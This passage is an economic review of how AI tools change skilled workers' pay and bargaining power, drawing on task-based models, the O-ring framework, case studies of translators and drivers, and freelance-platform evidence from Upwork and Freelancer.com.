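Better tools have an uncertain effect on the value of expertise. Electricians who work faster with them, for example, may drive down the price of their work. Acemoglu and colleagues consider technology clearly good for workers only when it creates new tasks, because those tasks create demand for skills that nobody yet has.

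The pulse oximeter is an example of expertise-levelling. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen used to take one person to draw blood, another to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With the device, a medical technician can do it in seconds. Technicians become more valuable because they can now do this work. The skills of the people who used to do it become less scarce and therefore somewhat less valuable, unless those people can move to harder work such as diagnosing complicated cases.

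Acemoglu and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI tool for aircraft mechanics that would have similar effects. It would read diagnostic data and photographs and suggest which tests to run. Every mechanic could handle harder faults, but junior mechanics would gain most, and senior ones would face new competition for work that only they used to do. If a different tool could direct an untrained person through each step, airlines would have no reason to keep paying for mechanics' training, and wages would fall even if airlines hired more people.

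The experiments in which AI narrowed gaps in performance mostly compared people already doing similar work. They provide little evidence about whether outsiders could enter an occupation, which also depends on rules such as licensing requirements. AI might teach a paralegal to draft as well as a lawyer, but a client who needs a licensed lawyer would still have to hire one.

### A forecast in which easier work narrows inequality

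*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates how entry of this kind could affect pay across the American economy. In its model, workers have manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and every task requires some level of each. When a worker's skill falls short of a requirement, her output is multiplied by exp(−0.044 × gap²), so a gap of one step reduces output by about 4 per cent and a gap of three steps reduces it by about 33 per cent.

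AI can speed up a task, automate it or lower its skill requirements. Althoff and Reichardt call the last of these simplification. Simplification raises the output of people who were far below the requirement much more than that of people who were close to it, and doesn't change the output of those who already met it.

Simplification also affects prices. Althoff and Reichardt assume that people buy about 1.57 per cent more of an occupation's output when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. If simplification lowers one requirement by a step, and enough people enter to raise the occupation's output by 20 per cent relative to others, its relative price falls by about 11 per cent.

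| Worker's skill before AI | Change in her output | Change in what she could earn in this occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirement | None | −11% |
| One step short | +4.5% | −7% |
| Three steps short | +25% | +11% |

These changes are relative to pay elsewhere, which may also be rising. To estimate the overall effect, Althoff and Reichardt used the work histories of a group of Americans surveyed since 1979. They also had language models rate how AI could affect 19,530 tasks if it progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly.

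With moderate progress, average pay rises by 28 per cent. The ratio of 90th-percentile pay to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if progress is slow and 33 per cent if it is rapid. Most of the rise in average pay comes from faster work, but inequality falls because of simplification and would otherwise rise slightly. Simplification on its own lowers average pay by about 3 per cent, because people learn less from easier work. The very highest earners gain almost nothing. Verbal skills lose the most value, so law graduates fare worse than engineers.

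The gain in average pay is much less certain than the fall in inequality. When Althoff and Reichardt added the cost of learning to use AI, estimated at about a quarter of a worker's output, average pay rose by only 0.3 per cent, while the inequality ratio still fell by 15 per cent. They inferred that cost from how many people used AI at work in 2024, so their estimate may now be too high.

Job adverts offer some direct evidence of simplification. Since 2022, American adverts have used less specialist language in the occupations that AI was expected to simplify most, with no such trend before. By early 2026, an occupation one standard deviation more open to simplification had fallen behind by about 0.4 standard deviations on a measure like Autor and Thompson's. Employers may also have changed how they write adverts, perhaps by using AI, so this does not prove that the jobs became easier.

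Althoff and Reichardt, like Autor and Thompson, assume that employers compete fully for workers and pay them all the value they add. Their forecast therefore cannot show whether employers would use a larger pool of applicants to keep more of that value. It also leaves out unemployment by assuming that anyone who loses a job finds another.

### Which workers lose

Suppose 100 people hold a skilled job that pays 75. AI makes the job easier, 60 people who earned 50 elsewhere move in, and pay settles at 65. The original workers each lose 10, and the newcomers each gain 15. Average pay in the occupation falls from 75 to 65, but the average across all 160 people barely changes, from 65.6 to 65, so a claim that workers lose from this change has to specify which workers.

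The argument that AI weakens skilled workers' bargaining power is about the original 100 workers, so it could be right even if AI raised most people's pay. The newcomers earn more, but they do not necessarily gain bargaining power, because the tool that let them enter the field will also let others enter and replace them.

The original workers may also have paid for years of training that newcomers can skip. Althoff and Reichardt forecast that the gains will vary most among older workers, some of whom have spent their careers building skills that AI makes less valuable.

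Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. They think ride-hailing apps probably explain both changes, since drivers no longer needed to know the streets or hold a taxi medallion, the permit that many cities required. The apps removed both barriers together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of satellite navigation. The figures also start about a decade before the apps did.

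### Why translators are a harder case

Translators fit the theory less well. Machine translation took over the hardest part of their work, which should have lowered their pay and brought in more people. Their pay did fall. According to the Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many agencies stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch. They now pay freelancers a lower rate to correct a machine translation, because they expect the work to go faster. According to AI Directory's summary of Financial Times figures, typical pay for American translators has fallen below the average for the whole economy.

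But the same figures show that translators' share of American employment has fallen by almost 20 per cent from its peak. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010, and found that translator employment was lower where more people used it.

One reason may be that the barrier never fell very far, because checking a translation properly still means comparing it with the original, which requires knowing both languages. Another may be that customers could now use machine translation themselves instead of paying a translator. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that when an occupation becomes more productive, people buy enough extra output to keep its workers employed. That doesn't seem to have happened in translation.

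Taxi drivers' knowledge lost its value because far more people could drive a taxi without it. Translators' knowledge is still scarce, but customers need less of it. A high barrier to entry does not protect workers whose main competitor is software, and the threat of automation explains their fall in pay better than competition from newcomers does.

Individual translators' losses are harder to estimate. One translator of legal and academic texts said that rates per word had fallen by about half. At that rate, she would have to translate twice as many words an hour to earn what she did before.

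The people who gained from machine translation may work in other occupations. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), a summary of Llanos-Paredes and Frey's research, reports that better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign-language skills. A salesperson who speaks only English may get a job that once required Spanish, and a bilingual colleague may lose the extra pay that Spanish used to bring.

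## When AI makes a skilled worker harder to replace

Translators lost out because customers needed less of what they knew. In other jobs AI may strengthen workers' position by taking over the routine work and leaving them the part that matters most. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who had warned of heavy white-collar job losses, said that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 per cent. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and so has more time to understand her client's aims and test a strategy. If clients are mainly paying for that judgement, she may become harder to replace. This is the best argument against the view that AI weakens skilled workers, and it holds even if AI does most of their tasks.

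### When every step has to go right

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production as a series of tasks that must all succeed for the product to have its full value. His theory is named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form,

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is the quality of one task. Because the qualities multiply, a weak step reduces the value of all the others.

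Suppose a legal case has five steps, and the result is worth 100 multiplied by the quality of each step, where 1 is perfect. A lawyer whose quality is 0.9 at every step produces a result worth 59. If AI then does four of the steps perfectly, the result is worth 90. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 in her remaining step now reduces the value by 10, compared with 7 before, because the other four steps are done better.

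Whether she is now harder to replace depends on where the possible replacement is weaker.

| | Output before AI | Output when AI perfects four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer with quality 0.9 at every step | 59 | 90 |
| Replacement weaker (0.8) only at the step AI cannot do | 52 | 80 |
| Replacement weaker (0.8) at every step | 33 | 80 |

Her lead over the first replacement grows from 7 to 10, but her lead over the second shrinks from 26 to 10. Under the O-ring formula, AI can therefore make her either harder or easier to replace. It makes her harder to replace only if her advantage was mostly in the step that AI cannot do.

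### More time for the remaining work

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply Kremer's idea to AI and account for how a worker divides her time among tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, she can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas sets out the steps. Suppose a worker has eight hours for two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is the product of the two. If she spends four hours on each, her output is 4 × 4 = 16. If AI does one task at a quality of 3, below her 4, she can spend all eight hours on the other, and output rises to 3 × 8 = 24. Output rises as long as the AI's quality is more than half of what hers was. In general, if AI takes over k of n tasks, output rises when its quality is more than ((n − k)/n)^((n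 − k)/k) times her original quality. If it takes over four tasks out of five, the threshold is about 67 per cent.

This assumes that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a strategy is unlikely to make it twice as good. If the quality of the remaining task could never exceed 5, output in the example would be 15, less than before. *Workflows and Automation* describes another limit, which is that doing one task can make people better at related ones. A lawyer may need to read some of the documents herself to give good advice, even if AI could read them.

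In Gans and Goldfarb's model, partial automation can raise labour income. If output in the base case rises from 100 to 130 while the worker's outside option U stays at 60 and the employer's fallback V at 10, the surplus doubles to 60 and her wage rises from 75 to 90. Her labour share still falls, from 75 to 69 per cent, because the employer takes half of the extra output. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds, in a model of a whole economy, that automation raises wages but raises output faster.

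The assumption that V stays at 10 is weak because a replacement can use the same AI. In the legal example, the replacement, who was weaker at every step, gained 47 from AI, while the stronger lawyer gained 31. With U fixed, the wage rises only if p rises by more than V does. If V rose to 40 in the base case, the wage would return to 75.

### When AI takes over the bottleneck

The last task left to humans protects a worker only while AI can't do it. Gans notes that once full automation becomes credible, her work may be worth more while the firm's alternatives to her also improve, so the effect on her pay is hard to predict. In the base case with p at 130, a machine worth 30 to the employer would cut her wage from 90 to 80, and the employer would replace her with a machine worth more than 70.

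Employers also have the strongest incentive to automate a job's last remaining task. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. At the first firm, the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, so the firm must keep paying someone. At the second, it is the only task left, so the firm saves the whole wage, which earlier automation may have raised. A worker's pay could therefore rise for years and then drop suddenly, much as in Autor and Thompson's model.

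AI may also take over tasks that people still do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several in a row. Suppose a person would make a report worth 5 more by doing one step in the middle, but handing the work to her and back would take time worth 8. The firm would let AI do that step too. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is indeed more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. People are more likely to keep a step they do better if it comes at the start or end of a job, as meeting the client often does, or if their advantage is large.

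Employers also decide which tasks make up a job. If AI reads scans, a hospital could have its radiologists both advise other doctors and monitor the AI, or it could assign the two tasks to different specialists. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that combining tasks into one job can save the top job while eliminating that of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. For example, a law partner might keep her bargaining power while the associate who reviewed her documents loses his job.

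Economists disagree about how long bottlenecks will last. According to Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk by the economists Jones and Tonetti, these "weak links" could delay explosive growth from AI by 75 years. That figure is for the whole economy, and the bottlenecks in office work could disappear much sooner. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) considers the stage when few tasks still need people. Total labour income then depends on the share of tasks that still need people multiplied by the productivity of the rest of the economy. If that share falls from 10 to 5 per cent, productivity has to double to keep labour income from falling.

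### Who gains when a job changes

Gans and Goldfarb assume that a worker is equally good at every task, but real people are not. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models occupations as bundles of tasks and lets each worker's skill vary from task to task. In the model, when AI takes over a task, workers divide the freed time among their other tasks in proportion to the time each already took. If document work took 20 per cent of a lawyer's week and client meetings 40 per cent, meetings would take 50 per cent once AI did the document work.

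The change in job content then affects her pay by roughly

exposure × (her skill at the remaining tasks − her skill at the automated task),

with skill measured in logarithms and exposure meaning the automated task's share of her time. If exposure is 0.2 and she is 0.5 better at the remaining tasks, her pay rises by about 10 per cent. A colleague whose strength was documents, by the same margin, loses about 10 per cent. Any effect on the whole occupation comes on top of this.

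They estimated skills from the careers of about 6,000 Americans between 1979 and 2018. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, her engineering wage indicates her coding skill and, once that is known, her wage as an economist indicates her writing skill. They then supposed that AI fully automated the processing and analysis of records while the price of each occupation's output stayed fixed. Average pay rose in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who had held those jobs beforehand lost on average. Many of those who stayed gained, while those who left, mostly people who had been especially good at handling records, lost heavily. People who moved in from other occupations gained the most. An occupation's average pay could therefore hide losses among the workers whose bargaining power is at issue.

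A newer version by Freund and Mann (2026) lets prices adjust and has AI take over part of many tasks at once. Moderate exposure raises workers' pay on average because they can concentrate on what they do best, but high exposure lowers it because machines take over that work. Workers who stay in highly exposed occupations see both the largest gains and the largest losses. Freund and Mann describe the losers as "trapped" because AI also lowers what they could earn in the jobs they would most likely move to, which is their outside option in the bargaining formula.

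In this projection, the returns to social skills and skilled manual work rise, while the return to analytical skills falls. Low earners gain more than high earners, and inequality also narrows in Althoff and Reichardt's forecast. Both results are bad news for many skilled knowledge workers, whose pay depends heavily on analysis. The outlook is better for a lawyer who is stronger with clients than with documents.

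These are projections, and the model only partly matches the past. It reproduces the rise in pay for social skills after 2000, but the average pay it gives each occupation has a correlation of only 0.49 with actual pay. The ratings of what AI can automate are from 2023 and 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then, so more jobs have probably moved into the range where the model predicts losses. Like Althoff and Reichardt's model, this one leaves out employers' power to hold pay down.

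### Skills that only people have

Wong argues that some bottlenecks are permanent because AI learns from records, mostly text, while some human skill comes from living through a situation and leaves no adequate record. His examples include a teacher who notices that a student has stopped listening and a doctor who has helped many patients through bad news. In his view, tasks that require such skill will stay with people however cheap computing becomes.

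In Wong's model, people spend a growing share of their money on these tasks as AI makes everything else cheaper. The supply of people with the skill is limited, so their pay rises, but it overtakes pay for ordinary cognitive skill only if the remaining human tasks depend heavily enough on this kind of experience.

Wong's evidence mostly concerns which jobs involve such skills. Among 746 American occupations, those that involve more caring, persuading and negotiating also score higher on measures of AI exposure, mainly because many professional jobs combine these skills with analysis. Registered nurses and paralegals can therefore look similarly exposed, even though nurses' work depends far more on dealing with people.

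He also describes IKEA, which introduced a chatbot called Billie in 2021. Within two years it was resolving about 47 per cent of customer inquiries. Rather than cut staff, IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion, or roughly €150,000 per worker. This is good evidence that automation need not destroy jobs, but weaker evidence that it gives workers more bargaining power, because a company that can retrain so many people can probably train their replacements too.

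Wong's premise about training data may also be wrong. AI companies can record conversations, video and the results of advice, and a system might learn from these records much of what a clinician learns from experience. Some customers may still prefer a person. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* notes that Starbucks increasingly automated its coffee-making and then moved back towards staff. That preference would protect work in which customers value personal contact, but probably not work they don't see being done, such as drafting contracts.

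### Cheaper work and the demand for it

If AI lets each lawyer do more, legal work should become cheaper, and clients may buy more of it. Whether the number of lawyers grows or shrinks depends on how much more they buy. Suppose 100 lawyers each become 50 per cent more productive and competition cuts the price by a third. If each 1 per cent fall in price raises purchases by about 1.5 per cent, the number of lawyers grows to 122. If it raises purchases by only about 0.5 per cent, the number shrinks to 82.

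In this example p stays at 100, because each worker produces 50% more but each unit sells for a third less. Demand can therefore raise her pay only by improving her outside option, U. If rival firms are hiring and U rises from 60 to 70, her wage rises from 75 to 80. If they are cutting staff and U falls to 50, her wage falls to 70. This reply holds only if demand responds strongly to price and rival employers meet that demand by hiring people like her rather than buying more software.

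The more hopeful forecasts partly assume that demand responds strongly to price. Freund and Mann's forecast assumes a stronger response than Althoff and Reichardt's, using a figure from research that predates generative AI. Neither forecast bases this assumption on observing what customers do when AI makes legal advice or software cheaper.

Long-run history supports this reply. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the economist Benjamin Jones notes that 80 to 90 per cent of Americans worked in farming in the 18th century and fewer than 2 per cent do today. Real income per worker has risen about 25-fold, and workers still receive around two thirds of national income. Corn now sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4, largely because moving, processing and selling them still takes people.

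Jones concludes that workers do best when machines are far better than they are. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than workers replaces them without making the product much cheaper. But the gains from farm machinery were spread over two centuries, and many went to people who had never farmed. Jones accepts that a displaced worker's next job may be worse, especially if she was very good at the old one.

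Recent evidence from individual companies is mixed. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey said his company Block would shrink from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. IKEA instead found new work for its staff. Imas points to radiology, where American regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools, which so far assist doctors rather than replace them. The argument depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall, and none of these cases measures that.

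### Working without an employer

AI could also raise U by making it easier to leave and work independently. Suppose a lawyer working alone, with AI doing the research and paperwork, could sell 110 worth of advice and would spend 35 on software, insurance and finding clients. She could earn 75 without an employer, so U rises from 60 to 75. With p at 130 and V at 10, her wage would be 97.5 instead of 90.

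She can benefit from the option of independent work without leaving, but only if it is better than the best job she could get elsewhere. If independent work would bring in only 55, U stays at 60. AI makes drafting easier but doesn't give her clients who trust her, and her employer may hold what she would need to succeed alone, such as the client list or the firm's reputation.

The same tools also help the lawyer's competitors set up on their own. Freund and Mann suggest, speculatively, that people who could not write code may now become software engineers by directing AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that AI raises what each person produces but also makes skills less scarce by enlarging the pool of people who can do the work. Independent work improves the lawyer's position only if the gain in productivity outweighs the loss of scarcity,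 so that her fees hold up when others can offer the same service. Prices on freelance platforms provide a partial test, because they are what an independent worker can expect to be paid.

### Who receives what workers lose

An employer may not keep what it gains when a worker's bargaining power falls. Competing firms may pass the gain on to customers, and AI suppliers may capture it through their prices. In the earlier case, standardization raised p to 110 and V to 30, and the wage fell from 75 to 70. Suppose the AI costs 12 a year regardless of who holds the job, and competition later forces the employer to cut its prices by 3.

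| | Before AI | With free AI | With a fee of 12 | With the fee and lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 75 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Employer | 25 | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| AI supplier | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Customers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The fee and the price cut lower p and V by the same amount, so the surplus and the wage don't change. In the last column, the employer earns no more than it did before AI, yet the worker is 5 worse off. So flat profits at law firms or software companies would not show that their staff had kept their bargaining power. Workers share some of the customers' gains because they buy things too, but a lawyer's savings from cheaper legal services are unlikely to make up for a pay cut.

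Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model an AI supplier with little competition. The supplier can charge a fee for each use, which raises its customers' production costs, and a fee for access, which keeps some firms from starting up. A monopolist normally charges both, and if a government caps one, the monopolist raises the other. An access fee would also be a heavy burden for someone working alone, who has no colleagues to share it with.

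The AI supplier's price is limited because firms would go back to hiring people if it charged too much. The limit depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere. If they would return for a wage of 60, AI that does the same work must cost less than 60. The worse their alternatives, the less pay they would accept, and the less the supplier can charge.

Athey and Scott Morton show that a higher price for AI can hurt the workers it displaced, although economists would usually expect it to help them by leading firms to hire some back. If AI does a task entirely, the supplier can raise its price considerably without making people the cheaper choice, so firms rehire nobody. The displaced workers, already on lower wages, then also pay more for what AI helps to produce, which Athey and Scott Morton call a double harm. Their model assumes that the country imports its AI, so the supplier's profits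 go abroad, and it is theoretical, with no estimates of how large the fees would be. Competition between several suppliers of similar AI models would hold the fees down, and more of the gain would go to employers or their customers.

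## Evidence from freelance platforms

Online freelance platforms are a good place to test the second premise, that employers come to treat workers as interchangeable. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client can compare many writers, programmers or designers, each with a posted hourly rate, and hire one for a single job. If AI has led clients to see these freelancers as interchangeable, clients should now give more weight to price and less to skill and experience.

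### What predicts who gets hired

Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from the start of 2021 to March 2026. All of them had started at least one contract in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and together they completed 2.26 million contracts. Work was spread very unevenly, and freelancers won no contracts in just over half of all freelancer-quarters.

They sorted what clients could see on a profile into four groups. Three were signals of skill: the freelancer's description of herself, her credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio) and her reputation (ratings and feedback from earlier clients). The fourth was her hourly rate. Because most of a profile is text, they used a language model to turn it into lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, so they did not have to decide in advance which degrees or skills mattered. For each quarter, they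 fitted a statistical model that used all four groups to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win. It explained about a third of the variation.

The researchers used Shapley values to measure how much each group of variables contributed to a prediction. This method adds the groups in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter. For one freelancer, the model predicts 3 contracts from her skill signals alone, 2.2 from her price alone and 3.6 from both. Her skill signals add 1 contract if they come first and 1.4 if they come after price, so their Shapley value is 1.2. The value for price is 0.4, and the two add up to the 1.6 contracts by which her prediction exceeds the average.

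Siddiq and Zhang compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT in fields with different exposure to AI. They measured a field's exposure as the share of its tasks for which a language model alone could cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. Translation was the most exposed field, and audio production was among the least. They also split freelancers into halves, once by how much their skill signals had helped them before ChatGPT and once by hourly rate, to see whether the better-placed half lost its advantage.

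| Change in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed fields | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of skill signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of higher-priced freelancers | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients increasingly see freelancers as interchangeable. Work moved towards cheaper freelancers, whereas it should have moved towards expensive ones if clients had come to treat a high rate as a mark of quality. The changes also grew over time, so they were probably not a brief reaction to ChatGPT's release.

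### Less interest in skill, or less work

The 7.8 per cent fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because a profile shows a freelancer's field as well as her skill. If clients wanted fewer translators but chose among them exactly as before, describing yourself as a translator would predict fewer contracts, and the contribution of skill signals would fall even though clients cared about skill as much as ever. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four contributions together must fall by about as much as demand does, but they stress that the contribution of price rose anyway. That rise is stronger evidence, but it could also have happened if clients in every field had become keener on low prices and freelancers in exposed fields charged less than average.

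Comparing strong and weak profiles largely avoids this problem but has another. Siddiq and Zhang measured demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, to include quarters with none. On this scale, equal percentage losses narrow the gap between busy freelancers and less busy ones. If one freelancer goes from 20 contracts to 10 and another from 2 to 1, both lose half their work, yet the measured gap falls from 1.95 to 1.70. Freelancers with strong profiles were generally busier already, so some of the 6.2 per cent, perhaps a large part, may reflect falling demand rather than a smaller premium for skill.

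The shift towards cheaper freelancers is probably less affected by this, because posted rates had little to do with the strength of a profile. It is the study's best evidence of commoditization, but it is clear only in the final year. To check whether the results could be due to chance, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 fields 2,000 times. In about one shuffle in eight, the shift in that year was at least as large as the real one. Only 0.5 per cent of shuffles matched both that shift and the narrowing of the gap between strong and weak profiles.

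The data are also limited because Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile and posted rate only once, in March 2026. This is the smaller concern, since credentials change slowly and, where they could see what clients had paid per hour, one freelancer's rate varied much less over time than rates varied between freelancers. The bigger concern is that the data exclude anyone who had closed their account by then. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which also reviews research on freelancing, describes work by Yiu and colleagues in which falling demand led some freelancers to withdraw from a platform. If the freelancers who lost most were the most likely to leave Upwork, the true losses were larger than the measured ones.

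The exposure scores are also dated. Software developers score 0.05 and graphic designers zero, although AI can now write programs and produce images. If AI also made designers and programmers more interchangeable, comparing translators with them understates AI's effect on translators.

Finally, the model predicts who wins contracts but does not explain why. Siddiq and Zhang had no data on freelancers' cover letters, the order in which Upwork listed search results, or the choices of individual clients. Clients may have come to value skill differently, or those who cared most about it may have left the platform.

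### Work that clients no longer buy

Other studies of freelancers measure lost work, which is closer to automation than to commoditization. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) examines about 80,000 Upwork freelancers between January 2022 and April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers offering writing, editing and proofreading started 2 per cent fewer jobs a month than those in less affected occupations, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. The fall in jobs looks small partly because most freelancers start no job in a typical month. The chance of starting at least one fell by about a tenth.

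Among writers who got work in a given month, the number of jobs fell by 4.7 per cent and earnings by 5.1 per cent. The earnings figure is imprecise, but there is no sign that clients were paying much less per job. In the first few months, then, freelancers mainly lost work rather than accepting lower pay for the same work.

Hui and colleagues found almost identical losses among designers and artists after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022. The wider economy was also changing in late 2022, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns that a fall in demand for exposed work is hard to interpret if economic shocks caused part of it. Similar losses in different occupations at different dates make AI a more likely cause.

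A strong record did not protect freelancers. Hui and colleagues compared them by past earnings, number of earlier jobs, client ratings and hourly rate, and those who ranked higher usually seemed to lose more. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, especially for income, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. In a later Brookings article, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers state the result more firmly and suggest that clients saw less reason to pay extra for a high reputation. The original paper also suggests that experienced freelancers may have been doing work that AI replaces most easily, or may have lost customers because they kept their prices high.

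Job posts fell by much more than contracts did. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs on a large freelance platform had fallen 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work, such as data entry and video editing. Their 2024 working paper reported falls of about 30 per cent for writing, 21 per cent for software and web development, and 10 per cent for engineering. As few as a quarter of posts on this platform led to a hire, so a fall in posts need not mean an equal fall in paid work.

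Each remaining post in the affected fields drew 8.6 per cent more bids, which should have strengthened clients' position. Yet clients' maximum budgets rose by 5.7 per cent. In an article for Imperial College London, Zhu suggested that AI had replaced the simpler, shorter jobs and left the complex ones, for which freelancers can charge more. That would raise average budgets even if no one earned more. For example, if five simple jobs pay $50 each and five complex ones pay $150, the average is $100, and losing two of the simple jobs raises it to $112.50.

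If the remaining work is harder, clients should also care more about skill, but Siddiq and Zhang found the opposite. The studies cover different platforms, and Demirci and colleagues' data end in July 2023, so both could be right. Clients may also still value skill in some fields and not in others. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short jobs. In work that complements AI, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

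### What firms spend instead

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), who works at the expense-management company Ramp, tracked the spending of American companies that had bought work on Upwork, Fiverr or similar platforms in early 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of these companies' total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

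Some of these companies would probably have stopped using freelancers anyway, because Stevens chose companies that were using them at the start. Comparing companies by how much they had relied on freelancers is a better test. Those that had relied on them more increased their AI spending earlier and by more, and cut their freelance spending by more. Among the companies that had relied on freelancers most, each $1 cut from freelance spending went with about 3 cents of extra spending on AI, compared with 30 cents in the next group.

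These figures do not mean AI can do a dollar's worth of freelance work for 3 cents, because companies may have dropped some of the work or given it to their own staff. Stevens also could not see the cost of the employees who run the AI tools. The companies that relied most on freelancers had spent unusually heavily on them in late 2021, so part of the later fall in their spending may have had nothing to do with AI. But if the true cost is anywhere near this range, it greatly improves a client's fallback. A freelancer who asks $500 for an article may be competing with software that costs the client a few dollars and whose output takes an hour to check.

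### How clients' choices reach the price

None of these studies shows directly that freelancers cut their rates because clients began to see them as interchangeable. Siddiq and Zhang had only one posted rate per freelancer, and Hui and colleagues found that top freelancers had not lowered their prices significantly by April 2023. Economic theory suggests how this could happen. In the model behind *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, freelancers bid their cost plus a mark-up that depends on how sensitive to price they think clients are.

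In the standard version of this theory, if a freelancer loses 3 per cent of her work whenever she raises her price by 1 per cent, her most profitable price is one and a half times her cost. If she could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, that is her cost, and she charges $30. If clients come to see other freelancers as closer substitutes and she now loses 5 per cent of her work for the same increase, her most profitable price falls to $25. Her rent per hour halves from $10 to $5, even though she works as well as before.

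Prices can also fall because clients know how quickly AI does the work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. Their accounts suggest that clients who use the same tools base the price on the faster time. If a $200 job took ten hours and now takes four, a client who knows this may offer $80. The freelancer still earns $20 an hour, but the client gets all the savings from the faster work. Thirty interviews cannot show how common this is.

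### When every application reads well

Strong freelancers could also lose their advantage because clients can no longer tell who is strong. Applications help clients choose partly because good applicants find it easier to write convincing ones, an idea the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. If anyone can produce a tailored application in seconds, clients learn very little from one.

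Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the freelancer spent on it. Before tools like ChatGPT, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Freelancers who wrote better-tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After people began using these tools widely, clients gave tailored proposals much less weight, and such proposals no longer predicted success.

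Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average pay per job fell by 5 per cent. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less once clients chose mainly on price. Clients hardly gained, because the lower prices roughly offset the weaker work.

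These results look very much like commoditization, although nobody's ability changed in the simulation and AI did none of the work. If freelancers are interchangeable, clients do not care which one they hire. But clients would still pay for the better freelancer if abilities differ and only the applications have become uninformative, provided they could identify her. A short paid trial might then restore much of her advantage.

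Siddiq and Zhang argue that poor information cannot be the only explanation, because clients on Upwork also gave less weight to credentials and reputation, which are harder to fake than a well-written description. If unreliable writing were the only problem, clients should have relied more on ratings. But falling demand alone could have lowered the weight given to credentials and reputation, which would undermine this argument. Ratings may also be a poor substitute for a good proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in freelancers' ability, so a client who stopped trusting proposals would have had little except price to judge by.

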